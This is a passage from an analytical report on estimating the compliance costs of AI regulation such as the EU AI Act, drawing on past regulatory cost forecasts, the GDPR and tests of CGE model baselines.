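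Leaving out general-purpose models therefore probably changed the estimated total direct cost less than the guess about the high-risk share did, but it had more effect on the estimate of who pays. A few large developers, most of them outside the EU, now do some of the work that the 2021 figures assigned to thousands of firms. This could make compliance cheaper for a small company that builds a medical device on someone else's model, because the company receives documentation it could not have written itself. Renda and colleagues had made a similar point about certification, which costs less when a supplier does it once for all its customers.

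### How the set of covered firms can change

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under the stricter duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold does not rise as training runs grow, so a firm whose largest model is at a tenth of it will cross it in about 20 months if the firm's runs grow fourfold a year. Forecasts can also overestimate the number of covered models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power. The Commission may change the threshold or place a model below it under the stricter duties, so a forecaster has to predict the regulator's decisions as well as the industry's.

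With 12 developers, one entry or exit changes the count by about 8 percent. A merger of two developers would reduce the number of firms but might leave the number of models unchanged, which would raise costs per firm relative to costs per model. A merger could also change the size of possible fines, which the Act ties to a company's worldwide turnover. Nagrath contrasts Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year with a projected $13 billion a year from AI. A fine of 1 percent would be $130 million for the AI business alone, but $2.8 billion for the whole company. An independent developer that joined a group of this size would risk a much larger fine for the same breach. If a developer failed, the firms that had built high-risk products on its model would have to switch to another one, and might have to test and document those products again.

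Companies can also become developers by modifying open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This is more attractive when open models are nearly as good as the closed ones that companies can only rent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the number of days between each major open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

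| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real gap could be longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for cybersecurity skills.

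A small company can therefore download a model about as good as the best commercial product of a few months earlier. The measurements don't show how many companies do so. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models to automate repetitive work, and that this will draw investment into models for particular fields. If so, more firms will be adapting models than the Commission expected in 2021, when its survey showed companies mostly buying AI from outside suppliers.

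The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act set an indicative limit above which a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model developer. The modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, uses far less. Companies that adapt models probably come under the rules more often because their systems are on the high-risk list. A recruitment agency that adapts an open model to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power it used. The 2021 method would miss many such cases, because it assumes that each system costs €170,000 to develop, and falling AI prices make cheap systems more common.

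AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software, make it harder to define a single system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can handle tasks 8 to 12 hours long and that open models reach the same length about four months later. An office might replace three separate programs with one agent that sorts job applications, books travel and drafts letters, of which only sorting applications is high-risk. If regulators treat the whole agent as one high-risk system, the number of systems falls from three to one, but the covered share rises from a third to 100 percent. An assessment that multiplies a forecast number of systems by a fixed share would miss both changes.

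Agents and similar tools also let employees make their own software. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) describes a large European car company whose staff create 300 new apps a week on an internal AI platform. That is 15,600 a year, equal to 40 percent of the upper 2021 estimate for all high-risk systems in the EU. At €170,000 each, the apps would cost €2.7 billion a year to develop. The company surely doesn't spend that much on them, so a count based on spending would include very few of them.

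Bonefeld-Dahl warns that each of these apps could count as a new generative AI model and need its own documentation. This seems unlikely under the Commission's guidelines, because an app that sends requests to an existing model does not train a new one. Most of the apps are probably not high-risk. But if one in a hundred did something on the high-risk list, such as evaluating employees, this company would add 156 covered systems a year.

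### An industry estimate from 2026

Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital technology industry in Brussels. The same article, published in March 2026, puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, citing DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025). It also repeats Mueller's €31 billion figure in its title, and the prediction that AI investment could fall by 20 percent, without mentioning the reply from CEPS.

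The €3.3 billion equals the upper estimate by Renda and colleagues of global costs in 2025, assuming 10 percent of systems are covered. Their figure for the EU in the same projection was €726 million. The match could be a coincidence, but if DIGITALEUROPE took the number from the 2021 study, it is a five-year-old projection of global costs, not a measurement of what European firms pay.

The article gives a total but not the number of covered firms. It puts the initial cost for a company of 50 people with one high-risk product at €320,000 to €600,000. At the lower amount, €3.3 billion would cover the initial costs of about 10,000 such companies, less than half a percent of the 2.2 million manufacturers that Bonefeld-Dahl counts in Europe. If 2 percent of those manufacturers had to comply at that cost, the initial bill would be €14 billion.

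DIGITALEUROPE wants fewer firms to face these costs. Bonefeld-Dahl asks the EU to postpone the Act's deadlines and to move machinery, medical devices and radio equipment from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, where each product's existing safety law would remain the main source of requirements. Bonefeld-Dahl argues that these industries already follow strict safety rules and have shown no signs of harm from AI. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the organisation also aims to halve the regulatory burden on business in general. The European Commission had proposed simpler AI rules in November 2025, in *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025).

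## Estimating what compliance costs

Estimating the total cost of compliance requires the cost per system as well as the number of covered systems. In 2021, estimates for the AI Act ranged from about €6,000 to €29,000 per system, and no firm had yet complied, so there was no actual spending to check them against. Older rules offer better evidence because economists have studied, years later, what firms spent to comply with some of them, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety.

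### How past estimates turned out

The best-known comparison of forecast and actual costs is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000). It compares agencies' forecasts of direct cost with later studies for 28 rules, most of them from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. For the other 11, it was about right or the evidence was inconclusive.

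Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) published an earlier version under the same title, with 25 rules and a fuller breakdown. They counted a forecast as about right if the later figure fell within the agency's error range or within 25 percent of its estimate.

| What the agency forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
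| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Most of the apparent bias towards overestimation in the unit-cost row comes from state and foreign agencies, which overestimated unit costs for six of their seven rules. The EPA's estimates were too high for three rules and too low for four, and OSHA's were too high for three and too low for two. All three of the EPA's overestimates were for programmes that let firms trade permits.

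According to Harrington and colleagues, total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules achieved less than the agencies had expected. Since the forecasts overstated both costs and benefits, the lower costs don't show that the rules were better value than expected.

The sample may also lean towards overestimates. It includes only rules whose costs somebody had studied afterwards, and eight of the 25 used tolls, fees or tradable permits, which are rare among rules in general. Harrington and colleagues suggest that economists study such instruments more often because they like them. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of those eight rules.

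The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal rules for the president, made a larger comparison in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005). The report covers 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996 and uses the same 25 percent margin. It leaves out state rules, foreign rules, and forecasts made by industry.

| | Too high | About right | Too low | No later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
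| Costs | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefits | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |

OMB attributes the slight lean towards overestimated costs entirely to six energy-efficiency rules for household appliances, whose prices fell faster than the Department of Energy had expected. Without those rules, 12 cost estimates were too high, 12 were too low and 10 were about right.

Overestimates and underestimates were much less balanced in size than in number. Where OMB gives a size, the largest underestimate of cost was by a factor of 2, for the third brake light on cars. The largest overestimate was by a factor of 24, for a restriction on a strawberry pesticide, and four others were sixfold or more. Three of those five overestimates were for small pesticide rules, so they are weak evidence about the cost of regulation as a whole. OMB gives no size for some underestimates, including two where the technology OSHA had in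 mind turned out not to be feasible.

Those two rules, on coke ovens and lead smelters, show that a forecast can look too high or too low depending on whether one counts what firms spent or what full compliance would have cost. Harrington and colleagues recorded OSHA's total cost forecasts as too high because firms spent less. OMB recorded the same forecasts as too low because firms had not installed the controls that OSHA priced, and those controls would have cost more than OSHA estimated. The same ambiguity will arise with any AI rule that requires human review of automated decisions. If the reviewers approve everything within seconds, spending will be below forecast, although proper review may cost more than anyone predicted.

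The EPA later examined its own forecasts in *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations* (EPA, 2014), which used four case studies of rules issued between 1995 and 2005 to assess whether actual costs differed from the forecasts and why. Two of the rules applied to pulp and paper mills. Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Cost Estimates of the Cluster Rule*, found that the EPA had overestimated capital costs by 30 to 100 percent for one rule. For the other, it had overestimated capital costs by 25 percent and annual costs by 200 percent or more. By contrast, Kopits (2014), in *Retrospective Assessment of the Costs of EPA's 1998 Locomotive Emission Standards*, found that initial costs per locomotive were higher than the EPA had predicted. The total cost remained uncertain because railways bought more new locomotives than expected and rebuilt fewer old ones.

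The EPA called the evidence "insufficient to draw broad conclusions" about how it estimates costs. Its economists had trouble getting data, and Kopits relied mainly on expert opinion from the industry. The economists also struggled to separate compliance spending from other investments firms made at the same time. AGC's *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012), a construction trade association's response to an interim version, argued that the agency consistently underestimates costs, citing the association's own experience over a decade.

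*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits in a more recent set of 34 comparisons. Most of the earlier work points in the same direction. On this record, it would be a mistake to routinely halve official cost estimates.

### Why the estimates miss

Firms often comply in ways the regulator didn't foresee. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that firms' methods differed from the forecast for 10 of the rules. Many US statutes require the agency to show that a rule is achievable, so it picks a technology already in use and estimates its cost. Firms will use that technology only if they find nothing cheaper, so the estimate is closer to a maximum than to an average.

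The cheaper method can be very simple. In the 1970s, US officials expected a limit on a chemical residue in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows. In other cases the method is a new product. Most new American cars after 1991 had air conditioners that ran on a coolant nobody could manufacture commercially in 1986, when analysts first estimated the cost of phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The two years of rulemaking helped, because chemical firms spent them looking for substitutes. But expected technologies don't always succeed. OSHA had counted on new smelting processes to cut workers' exposure to lead, and the only US smelter using one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s.

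Firms may also organise the work differently from what regulators assume. The EPA assumed that each car plant would decide for itself how to meet a rule on paint fumes. Carmakers instead negotiated with paint suppliers for the whole company and kept one set of records for all their plants, which was cheaper. An AI developer with 20 covered products might likewise write most of its documentation once.

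Incomplete compliance also makes forecasts too high, because analysts usually assume that every covered firm obeys. If only seven in ten do, and each of those spends exactly what the analysts predicted, the forecast will be 43 percent above actual spending.

Much of the data on compliance costs comes from the firms that will have to pay them. These firms have a reason to exaggerate, but Harrington and colleagues point out that an honest firm may overestimate too. Before a rule is final, it isn't worth paying engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting it, so the firm quotes the price of standard equipment. Overestimates are less likely to be corrected, because firms complain when an agency's estimate is too low, but few people have a reason to complain when it is too high. Agencies also soften rules late in the process, sometimes days before publication, without always lowering the cost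 estimate to match.

Other errors make forecasts too low. US assessments normally include equipment and running costs but leave out managers' time, disrupted production and investment that firms decide against. Estimates of these omitted costs vary widely. One study of the steel industry found that a dollar of reported spending on pollution control was associated with as much as $12 of total cost. Another, of 11 industries, put the figure at 80 cents, which would mean the spending brought savings elsewhere. Analysts also sometimes miss a cost. For three hazardous-waste rules, the EPA left out the cost of items such as old batteries and fluorescent lamps, and when it later exempted them, it estimated the saving at $200 million.

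### Sulphur dioxide: a $1,500 forecast and a $75 price

In 1990 the US Congress required power plants to cut the sulphur dioxide emissions that cause acid rain. The government gave plants a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and let them trade the allowances or save them for later. A plant that can cut a ton for $100 will do so and sell the spare allowance to a plant that would have to spend $300 to cut a ton. With enough trading, the price settles near the cost of the most expensive ton that plants cut.

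Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions went as high as $1,500 a ton. Allowances sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 at the start of 1999. Part of the reason for the gap is technical. Coal plants mainly clean their exhaust with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide chemically.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide removed by a scrubber | 80–85% | about 95% |
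| Share of the time the scrubber works | about 85% | more than 95% |
| Low-sulphur coal that older boilers can take in a blend | 5% | up to 40% |

Better scrubbers explain only a little of the gap. If a plant keeps running while its scrubber is out of order, the forecast figures imply that the scrubber catches 68 to 72 percent of emissions, and the actual figures imply about 90 percent. The same equipment therefore costs 20 to 25 percent less per ton removed, which would bring $1,500 down to perhaps $1,150.

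Low-sulphur coal mattered more, because railway deregulation made it cheaper to ship to eastern power plants, and the plants found that they could burn far more of it than engineers had thought. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, call this an unanticipated consequence of the earlier railway reform. The reform would have cut emissions even without the new law. Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasters missed about two million tons of reductions from railway deregulation and other outside causes. This error in the baseline looks like an error in estimating the cost of compliance.

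The $1,500 estimate came from industry, though people often cite the low price as proof that the government exaggerated the programme's cost. Government forecasts of cost per ton were also too high, but the forecast of total cost for the first phase was about right. Many plants had already built scrubbers, and they cut emissions further than required to save allowances for the second phase. Those allowances pushed the price down, but the plants had still paid for the scrubbers. Fraas and colleagues likewise report that the few estimates of the programme's total cost are not far from the EPA's forecast.

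The allowance price later stopped being a meaningful measure of cost. Schmalensee and Stavins describe how court decisions, and the regulations that followed, led the allowance market to collapse.

### The General Data Protection Regulation

AI rules more often require paperwork, staff and software changes than equipment, so the closest precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations use personal data since May 2018. The European Commission proposed it in 2012 and forecast that replacing each country's data protection law with a single one would save companies working across the EU up to €2.3 billion a year. BEUC's *Proposal for a Data Protection Regulation* (2014), a summary by a European consumer organisation, also lists the saving from ending a duty to notify authorities about data processing, which had cost businesses about €130 million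 a year.

Britain's Ministry of Justice thought the burdens of the proposed European data protection reforms would "far outweigh" the benefits, the law firm Hunton reported in *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals* (2012).

Later research has found substantial costs. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The fall in new apps probably matters more, because many of the apps that disappeared may have had few users, while nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed. Using a model of the market, they estimate that consumers lost about a third of the value they got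 from apps, not counting the value of any privacy they gained.

Investors became more cautious too. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that young European technology firms received fewer rounds of funding, and less money, relative to American ones. The comparison covers only the period soon after the law took effect, and a strong year for American start-ups would widen the gap just as a weak year in Europe would.

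Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, come closest to measuring compliance cost. They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that, after the GDPR took effect, EU firms cut data storage by 26 percent and data processing by 15 percent relative to similar US firms. Firms behaved as though the law had raised the cost of data by 20 percent on average. This estimate reflects managers' caution as well as lawyers' time, whereas a count of hours would miss the caution. However, the GDPR requires firms not to keep data they don't need, so some of the fall in storage is what legislators wanted.

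In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente estimated that exposed companies lost about 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales. Small technology companies lost nearly twice the average share of profits, while large ones were hardly affected.

These studies do not disprove the forecast saving of €2.3 billion, because they did not measure it. A company with offices in ten countries may well spend less on reconciling ten laws. But €2.3 billion was less than 0.02 percent of the EU's output in 2012, so even small costs elsewhere would outweigh it. The forecast covered administrative work, while the largest effects that researchers later found were in products, investment and the use of data.

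### Which way will estimates for AI rules miss?

A major reason to expect overestimates of compliance costs is that firms can often choose how to comply. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) cites the EPA's reappraisal of its rule on mercury from power plants, in which the agency stressed the value of letting industry choose its own methods. AI rules often leave the method open as well. For example, a law that requires a risk assessment rarely specifies how a firm must produce it.

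AI may also do part of the compliance work. Suppose an assessment takes 120 hours, 80 of them spent gathering records and drafting. If an AI system cuts those 80 hours to 20, the total falls to 60. An estimate based on hours recorded before such tools existed would be twice the actual cost, even if analysts had measured the hours perfectly.

Some rules, however, require labour that AI would otherwise replace. When a law gives people a right to have a human reconsider an automated decision, a firm can't legally hand that review to software. Better AI can also increase the number of decisions to review. If software helps each reviewer work twice as fast, but cheaper AI leads the firm to automate three times as many decisions, review hours rise by 50 percent. Repeated assessments can also add hours. A firm that changes its model every three months and must reassess it each time does four assessments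 a year. At 60 hours each, this takes 240 hours, twice the 120 that analysts budgeted for one assessment.

Government procurement offers another reason to expect underestimates. Technical progress often makes regulation cheaper than forecast, and Harrington and colleagues ask why it seldom does the same for public projects. These tend to cost more than expected, especially when they are the first of their kind. Part of the explanation is that officials who choose the cheapest of several options are likely to pick one whose cost was underestimated. Lawmakers choosing among untested AI rules face the same risk. They also lack a physical standard such as tons of sulphur dioxide, which a power plant can measure, so a firm told to make its training data suitable may not know when it has done enough.

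Estimates for documentation and record-keeping are likely to prove too high within a few years, provided the rules don't multiply the number of documents. Estimates for human oversight, and for products that firms withdraw or never launch, are more likely to be too low. Adding all of these into one cost per system hides the difference. Analysts could instead list the hours that a rule reserves for people separately from those that software may take over, and test each under a different assumption about how AI improves.

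## Forecasting the economy without the rule

Some forecasts for the American sulphur dioxide programme went wrong partly because the baseline left out the effects of railway deregulation. Until about twenty years ago, most CGE modellers didn't forecast a baseline. When the US International Trade Commission studied import restraints in 2004, its data were for 1998, so it estimated how different that year's economy would have been without them. Dixon and Rimmer point out that officials deciding in 2004 wanted to know about a future year. For its next report, in 2007, the commission projected the economy to 2011 before estimating the effects of removing the restraints. Textiles, clothing and sugar were smaller in that projection than in 2005, so the commission avoided exaggerating the effect of removing their protection.

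### How modellers build a baseline

The commission's method starts with a historical simulation. Modellers reverse the closure, entering actual purchases, output and prices for some past period and solving for the shifts in taste and technology behind them. For household purchases, the equation is roughly

growth in purchases = effect of higher spending + effect of price changes + shift in taste

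Suppose higher spending per household should have raised newspaper purchases by 10 percent, and higher newspaper prices should have cut them by 4 percent. If purchases actually fell by 9 percent, the simulation attributes the gap of 15 percentage points to a shift in taste away from newspapers. Simulations of the US economy from 1992 to 2005 found such a shift, along with one towards luggage and travel trailers. The same procedure for industries showed rapid technical progress in financial services and slow or negative progress in childcare. Each shift is calculated as the change left over after accounting for the other factors in the equation, so it also includes any errors in the data and the elasticities.

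Modellers then assume that most of these shifts will continue at a similar pace. They also impose official forecasts of the whole economy, such as those of the Congressional Budget Office, because CGE modellers have no special skill in forecasting total output or investment. Since these forecasts fix output, employment and capital, the model solves for productivity. Productivity growth in the baseline therefore depends on the official forecasts, including any guess the forecasters make about what AI will add.

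These forecasts can be far off. In 1998, official forecasts were for US output to grow by 15.4 percent by 2005. It grew by 21.6 percent, although employment and capital both grew slightly less than expected. If labour earns about 70 percent of income, the forecasts implied that TFP would rise by about 2 percent over the seven years, while the actual figures imply that it rose by about 9 percent.

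### Forecasting 500 American commodities

Dixon and Rimmer made their forecasts of US output for 1998 to 2005 with USAGE, a CGE model that they developed with the commission. For each of its 503 commodities, they measured the error as

error = |forecast growth − actual growth| / (1 + actual growth / 100)

with growth in percent. This is the gap between forecast and actual output as a percentage of actual output. If output grew by 50 percent and the forecast was 35 percent, the error is 15 / 1.5 = 10 percent.

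They averaged these errors over all commodities, then calculated a ratio, M, by dividing that average by the average error of a forecast that extends each commodity's growth from 1992 to 1998. If the trend forecast in the example was 80 percent, its error is 30 / 1.5 = 20 percent and M is 0.5, so the model has half the trend forecast's error.

The average error was 18.9 percent. Total output grew by about 22 percent, but growth in individual products varied widely, from −66 percent for slippers to 218 percent for computer peripherals. M was 0.58, meaning the model's error was 42 percent smaller than the trend forecast's. In their 2013 chapter on validation, Dixon and Rimmer concluded that CGE forecasts can "comfortably beat" trends.

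However, a forecaster could probably have beaten the trend forecast without any model, by moving each commodity's trend halfway towards the average. Commodities that grew one percentage point more than others in 1992–98 grew, on average, less than half a point more in 1998–2005.

Part of the model's lead also came from the official forecasts. The trend in total investment pointed to growth of 74 percent by 2005, while the official forecast was 16 percent and actual growth was 26 percent. The more accurate investment forecast alone made the model's forecasts for computers, which firms buy as investment goods, much better than their trends. But the official forecasts underestimated housing investment so badly that the trend predicted residential construction better than the model did.

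In other cases the model's own equations improved the forecast. US output of railway equipment grew by about 74 percent in 1992–98 because railways were investing heavily, and extending that trend gave a forecast of 90 percent growth over the next seven years. In the model, the railways had plenty of equipment by 1998 and earned a low return on it, so they had little reason to buy more. The model forecast growth of 1.5 percent, but output fell by 9.3 percent.

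### Which assumptions caused the errors

The average error shrank as Dixon and Rimmer entered the true values for 1998–2005 into the model.

| Values entered into the model | Average error | M |
|---|---|---|
| Only information from 1998 | 18.9% | 0.58 |
| True macroeconomic and energy figures added | 17.7% | 0.54 |
| True trade figures added | 11.6% | 0.36 |
| True technology and tastes added | 4.6% | 0.14 |
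| All other true values added | 0% | 0 |

The "true" shifts in technology and taste come from a historical simulation of 1998–2005 with the same model, which solves for whatever shifts reproduce the actual outcome. The last row would therefore show zero even if the equations were wrong.

Correcting the official macroeconomic and energy forecasts lowered the average error by only 1.2 points, although those forecasts were far off. They missed most of the productivity growth, predicted that exports would grow by 57 percent when they grew by 24 percent, and predicted that the relative price of imported oil would rise by 12 percent when it quadrupled. The corrections probably made little difference because faster productivity growth across the whole economy does little to change which industries grow faster than others.

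Correcting the trade figures lowered the error by about 6 points, and correcting technology and tastes lowered it by about 7. Making the corrections in the opposite order gave almost the same result. Trade had a large effect, even though almost two thirds of the commodities had import shares below 15 percent, because the trade projections were so poor. A commodity's export growth in 1992–98 explains only 3 percent of the variation in export growth in 1998–2005, and for imports the figure is 7 percent. For example, annual US imports of butter swung between almost nothing and about $130 million.

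Smoothing the trade data hardly improved the forecasts, so Dixon and Rimmer suggested showing preliminary forecasts to industry experts. The worst forecast was for asbestos products, and an expert in 1998 could have corrected it because asbestos use was almost certain to decline. US exports of these products almost disappeared between 1992 and 1998 while imports grew, so the data implied that more asbestos was staying in the country. The historical simulation could fit these data only if makers of cars and aircraft were using more asbestos per unit of output, and the forecast extended that shift to 2005. The model forecast that output would grow by 51 percent, but it fell by 40 percent.

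### Forecasting 13 regions of the world

The Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), based at Purdue University, supplies a database and a standard CGE model of the world economy. Dixon and Rimmer (2023), in *Baseline validation with the GTAP model*, tested their method on a version of the model with 58 industries in each of 13 regions. They inferred shifts in technology and taste from 2004 to 2014, projected them to 2017, and compared the results with GTAP's data for that year. The test was easier than a real forecast because they entered the actual changes in each region's total output, employment and population.

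Repeating past percentage shifts would have given absurd results. India's share of world exports of plant fibres such as cotton rose from 2.7 percent in 2004 to 17.5 percent in 2014. At that growth rate, it would have passed 30 percent by 2017. The forecast instead projected each shift's contribution to a total, such as a region's imports of plant fibres.

The error measure was slightly different from the American one:

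error = 200 × |forecast − actual| / (forecast + actual)

If the forecast is $90 billion and the actual value is $110 billion, the error is 20 percent. The new test also measured output in US dollars, whereas the American test measured the volume of output, so unexpected changes in prices and exchange rates added to the new test's errors.

| Forecasting method | Average error | Average error, weighted |
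|---|---|---|
| Model with past technology and taste trends | 33.8–34.0% | 28.7–29.0% |
| Same, with true household spending added | 33.7% | 28.7% |
| Model without these trends | 31.9% | 27.4% |
| No model, past output growth extended | 34.4% | 30.0% |

The weighted average gives less influence to industries that are unusually small in a region, such as rice growing in Canada.

An error of 34 percent is like forecasting a fall of 17 percent for an industry that grew by 17 percent. It is almost twice the average error of the American test, even though the forecast covered three years instead of seven. The model reduced the error of the no-model forecast by only 1 to 2 percent with the past trends included, and by about 7 percent without them.

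### Data quality as an explanation

Dixon and Rimmer suggest several reasons for the poor result. Trends may not persist in the same way in every country, and poorer countries may follow the earlier path of richer ones. Three years may also be too short for random changes to average out, and the model had no forecasts of energy prices. They think the most likely reason is the data, which GTAP collects from researchers around the world, whereas a single agency supplies most of the data for the American model.

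They checked 45 figures that past growth had predicted especially badly. For 27 of them, the data for different years were probably incompatible. French communications output, for example, rose from $115 billion in 2014 to $316 billion in 2017, and they asked whether somebody had broadened the definition of the industry. The value of housing services in Mexico fell from $124 billion to $3 billion, which they called a likely mistake. Outside sources supported another 10 figures, including several that reflected a 45 percent fall in the price of oil. The evidence on the remaining 8 was inconclusive.

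The 45 figures are 6 percent of the total, but they account for about 42 percent of the weighted error of the no-model forecast. Without them, the forecast's average error would fall from 30 percent to about 18 percent. Errors in these figures can explain at most that reduction, because some of the 45 changes were real. Dixon and Rimmer checked only the most suspicious figures, so the remaining data may contain errors too.

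Bad data for 2017 can explain why all the forecast errors were large, but they don't easily explain why adding past trends made the forecast worse. Errors in the 2014 data could explain that. If the data overstate an industry's output in 2014, its growth up to 2014 looks too fast, and its output then appears to drop by 2017. However, Dixon and Rimmer consider the 2004 and 2014 data sound.

According to the Center for Global Trade Analysis' *GTAP Advisory Board Meeting Summary* (2025), GTAP has only one input-output table for most countries and uses it for every reference year. The table records what industries buy from one another. For these countries, the technology shifts in a historical simulation can't come from new measurements of those purchases, and may mostly reflect adjustments to match newer data on trade, energy and total output.

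### When past trends are worth projecting

Dixon and Rimmer treat the American test as evidence that technology trends persist. This evidence is indirect, because they compared the whole method with forecasts that extended output trends and did not report a run of the American model without the technology trends. The GTAP test did compare runs with and without the technology trends, and including them made the forecast about 2 points worse. Even in the American test, the projected shifts in technology and taste were poor, since replacing them with the true ones removed about 7 points of error.

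Both results can be right. Past trends are probably a better guide when one agency has measured the economy consistently and the forecast is long enough for temporary changes to cancel out. The GTAP test met neither condition. But nobody has shown that projecting detailed technology trends is a safe default, and the GTAP result is a reason not to assume it.

In *Creating a GTAP Baseline for 2014 to 2050*, Dixon and Rimmer (2024) left almost all of the trends out of their own baseline and kept only the shifts between labour and capital. They relied mainly on forecasts from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the International Energy Agency. For most regions, they assumed that productivity growth from 2029 to 2050 would equal its average for 2010 to 2028. This assumption rules out a lasting acceleration in those regions' productivity growth after 2028, from AI or anything else.

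Errors in the starting data also build up over such a long period. GTAP's data put Canada's 2014 trade deficit at 4.8 percent of its output, while OECD figures imply 0.9 percent. If the higher figure persisted for decades, Canada would accumulate implausibly large foreign debts in the model. The results for foreign assets and debts looked so unreasonable that Dixon and Rimmer didn't publish them.

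*Creating a GTAP baseline for 2014 to 2050 using shock-intensive simulations*, an article on the same project, describes a baseline in which investors look ahead, unlike the myopic firms in the Californian model. Investors' decisions in 2030 reflect prospects for the following decade.

GTAP has revised its 2017 data since the failed test, and Dixon and Rimmer recommend repeating the test, but nobody appears to have published a repeat. At GTAP's 2025 board meeting, its scientific council called for more coordinated testing of models, as energy modellers already do. The Center for Global Trade Analysis' *2026 GTAP Consortium Meeting Summary* (2026) reports that staff have cut the time needed to build the database from more than 20 hours to about 45 minutes, which makes it easier to test alternative data. They are also working on dividing communications and business services into narrower industries.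 This matters for AI rules because a model can't show how a rule affects AI companies if their output is a small part of a broad category.

### How a wrong baseline changes the estimated effect of a rule

A baseline error matters to a regulator if it changes the rule's estimated effect. In the simplest case, the forecast gets only the size of the covered industry wrong. If the industry turns out 19 percent larger than forecast, compliance costs will be about 19 percent higher, but the percentage effect on its output will be the same. The possible errors in coverage and unit cost for the EU's AI Act were much larger.

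Baseline errors are more serious when the industry would have changed anyway. Dixon and Rimmer give the example of a policy that closes coal mines. If the mines employ 10,000 people today but would employ only 4,000 in 2035 without the policy, closing them would reduce mining employment in 2035 by 4,000 jobs. A baseline that assumes no change would put the loss at 10,000.

A baseline can also determine the estimated benefits, as the forecast of cybercrime losses did in California's assessment.

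For an AI rule, the number of people who would work in the covered industry without it is especially uncertain. In the made-up economy, with an elasticity of 2, the review duty eliminated about 6,300 of the online service's 40,000 jobs. It created about 1,700 reviewer jobs after allowing for lower sales, for a net loss of about 4,600.

Suppose that, before the rule takes effect, AI reduces the service's staff to 10,000 while its sales and prices stay the same. The rule then eliminates about 1,600 jobs and still creates about 1,700, so its net effect on employment is close to zero. The two calculations use the same elasticity, number of firms and review hours, and differ only in the baseline.

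Analysts can test how much the baseline matters by simulating the same rule against more than one baseline. The GTAP results suggest running at least one baseline with past technology trends and one without them. For an AI rule, another baseline could assume a much smaller workforce in the covered industry. If the estimated job loss falls from 4,600 to almost nothing, as in the example, the assessment should report both figures and the staffing assumption behind each.

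## Predicting how industries and workers react

Dixon and Rimmer tested how well a CGE model forecasts the baseline. An assessment must also predict how firms, buyers and workers will react to a policy change. The best record of such predictions comes from trade agreements, because customs statistics later show what each country bought from the others, product by product.

### The North American Free Trade Agreement

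The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico over the following years. Economists advising governments on the agreement relied mainly on CGE models. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) examined three of the most prominent models and concluded that they "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade.

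Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern built one of the three, the Michigan model. Shikher's *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA* compares the model's 1992 predictions with how much each country's trade grew relative to its output from 1989 to 2008.

| | Predicted growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 4.3% | 66.7% |
| Canadian imports | 4.2% | 58.2% |
| Mexican exports | 50.8% | 120.3% |
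| Mexican imports | 34.0% | 64.2% |
| US exports | 2.9% | 39.2% |
| US imports | 2.3% | 46.2% |

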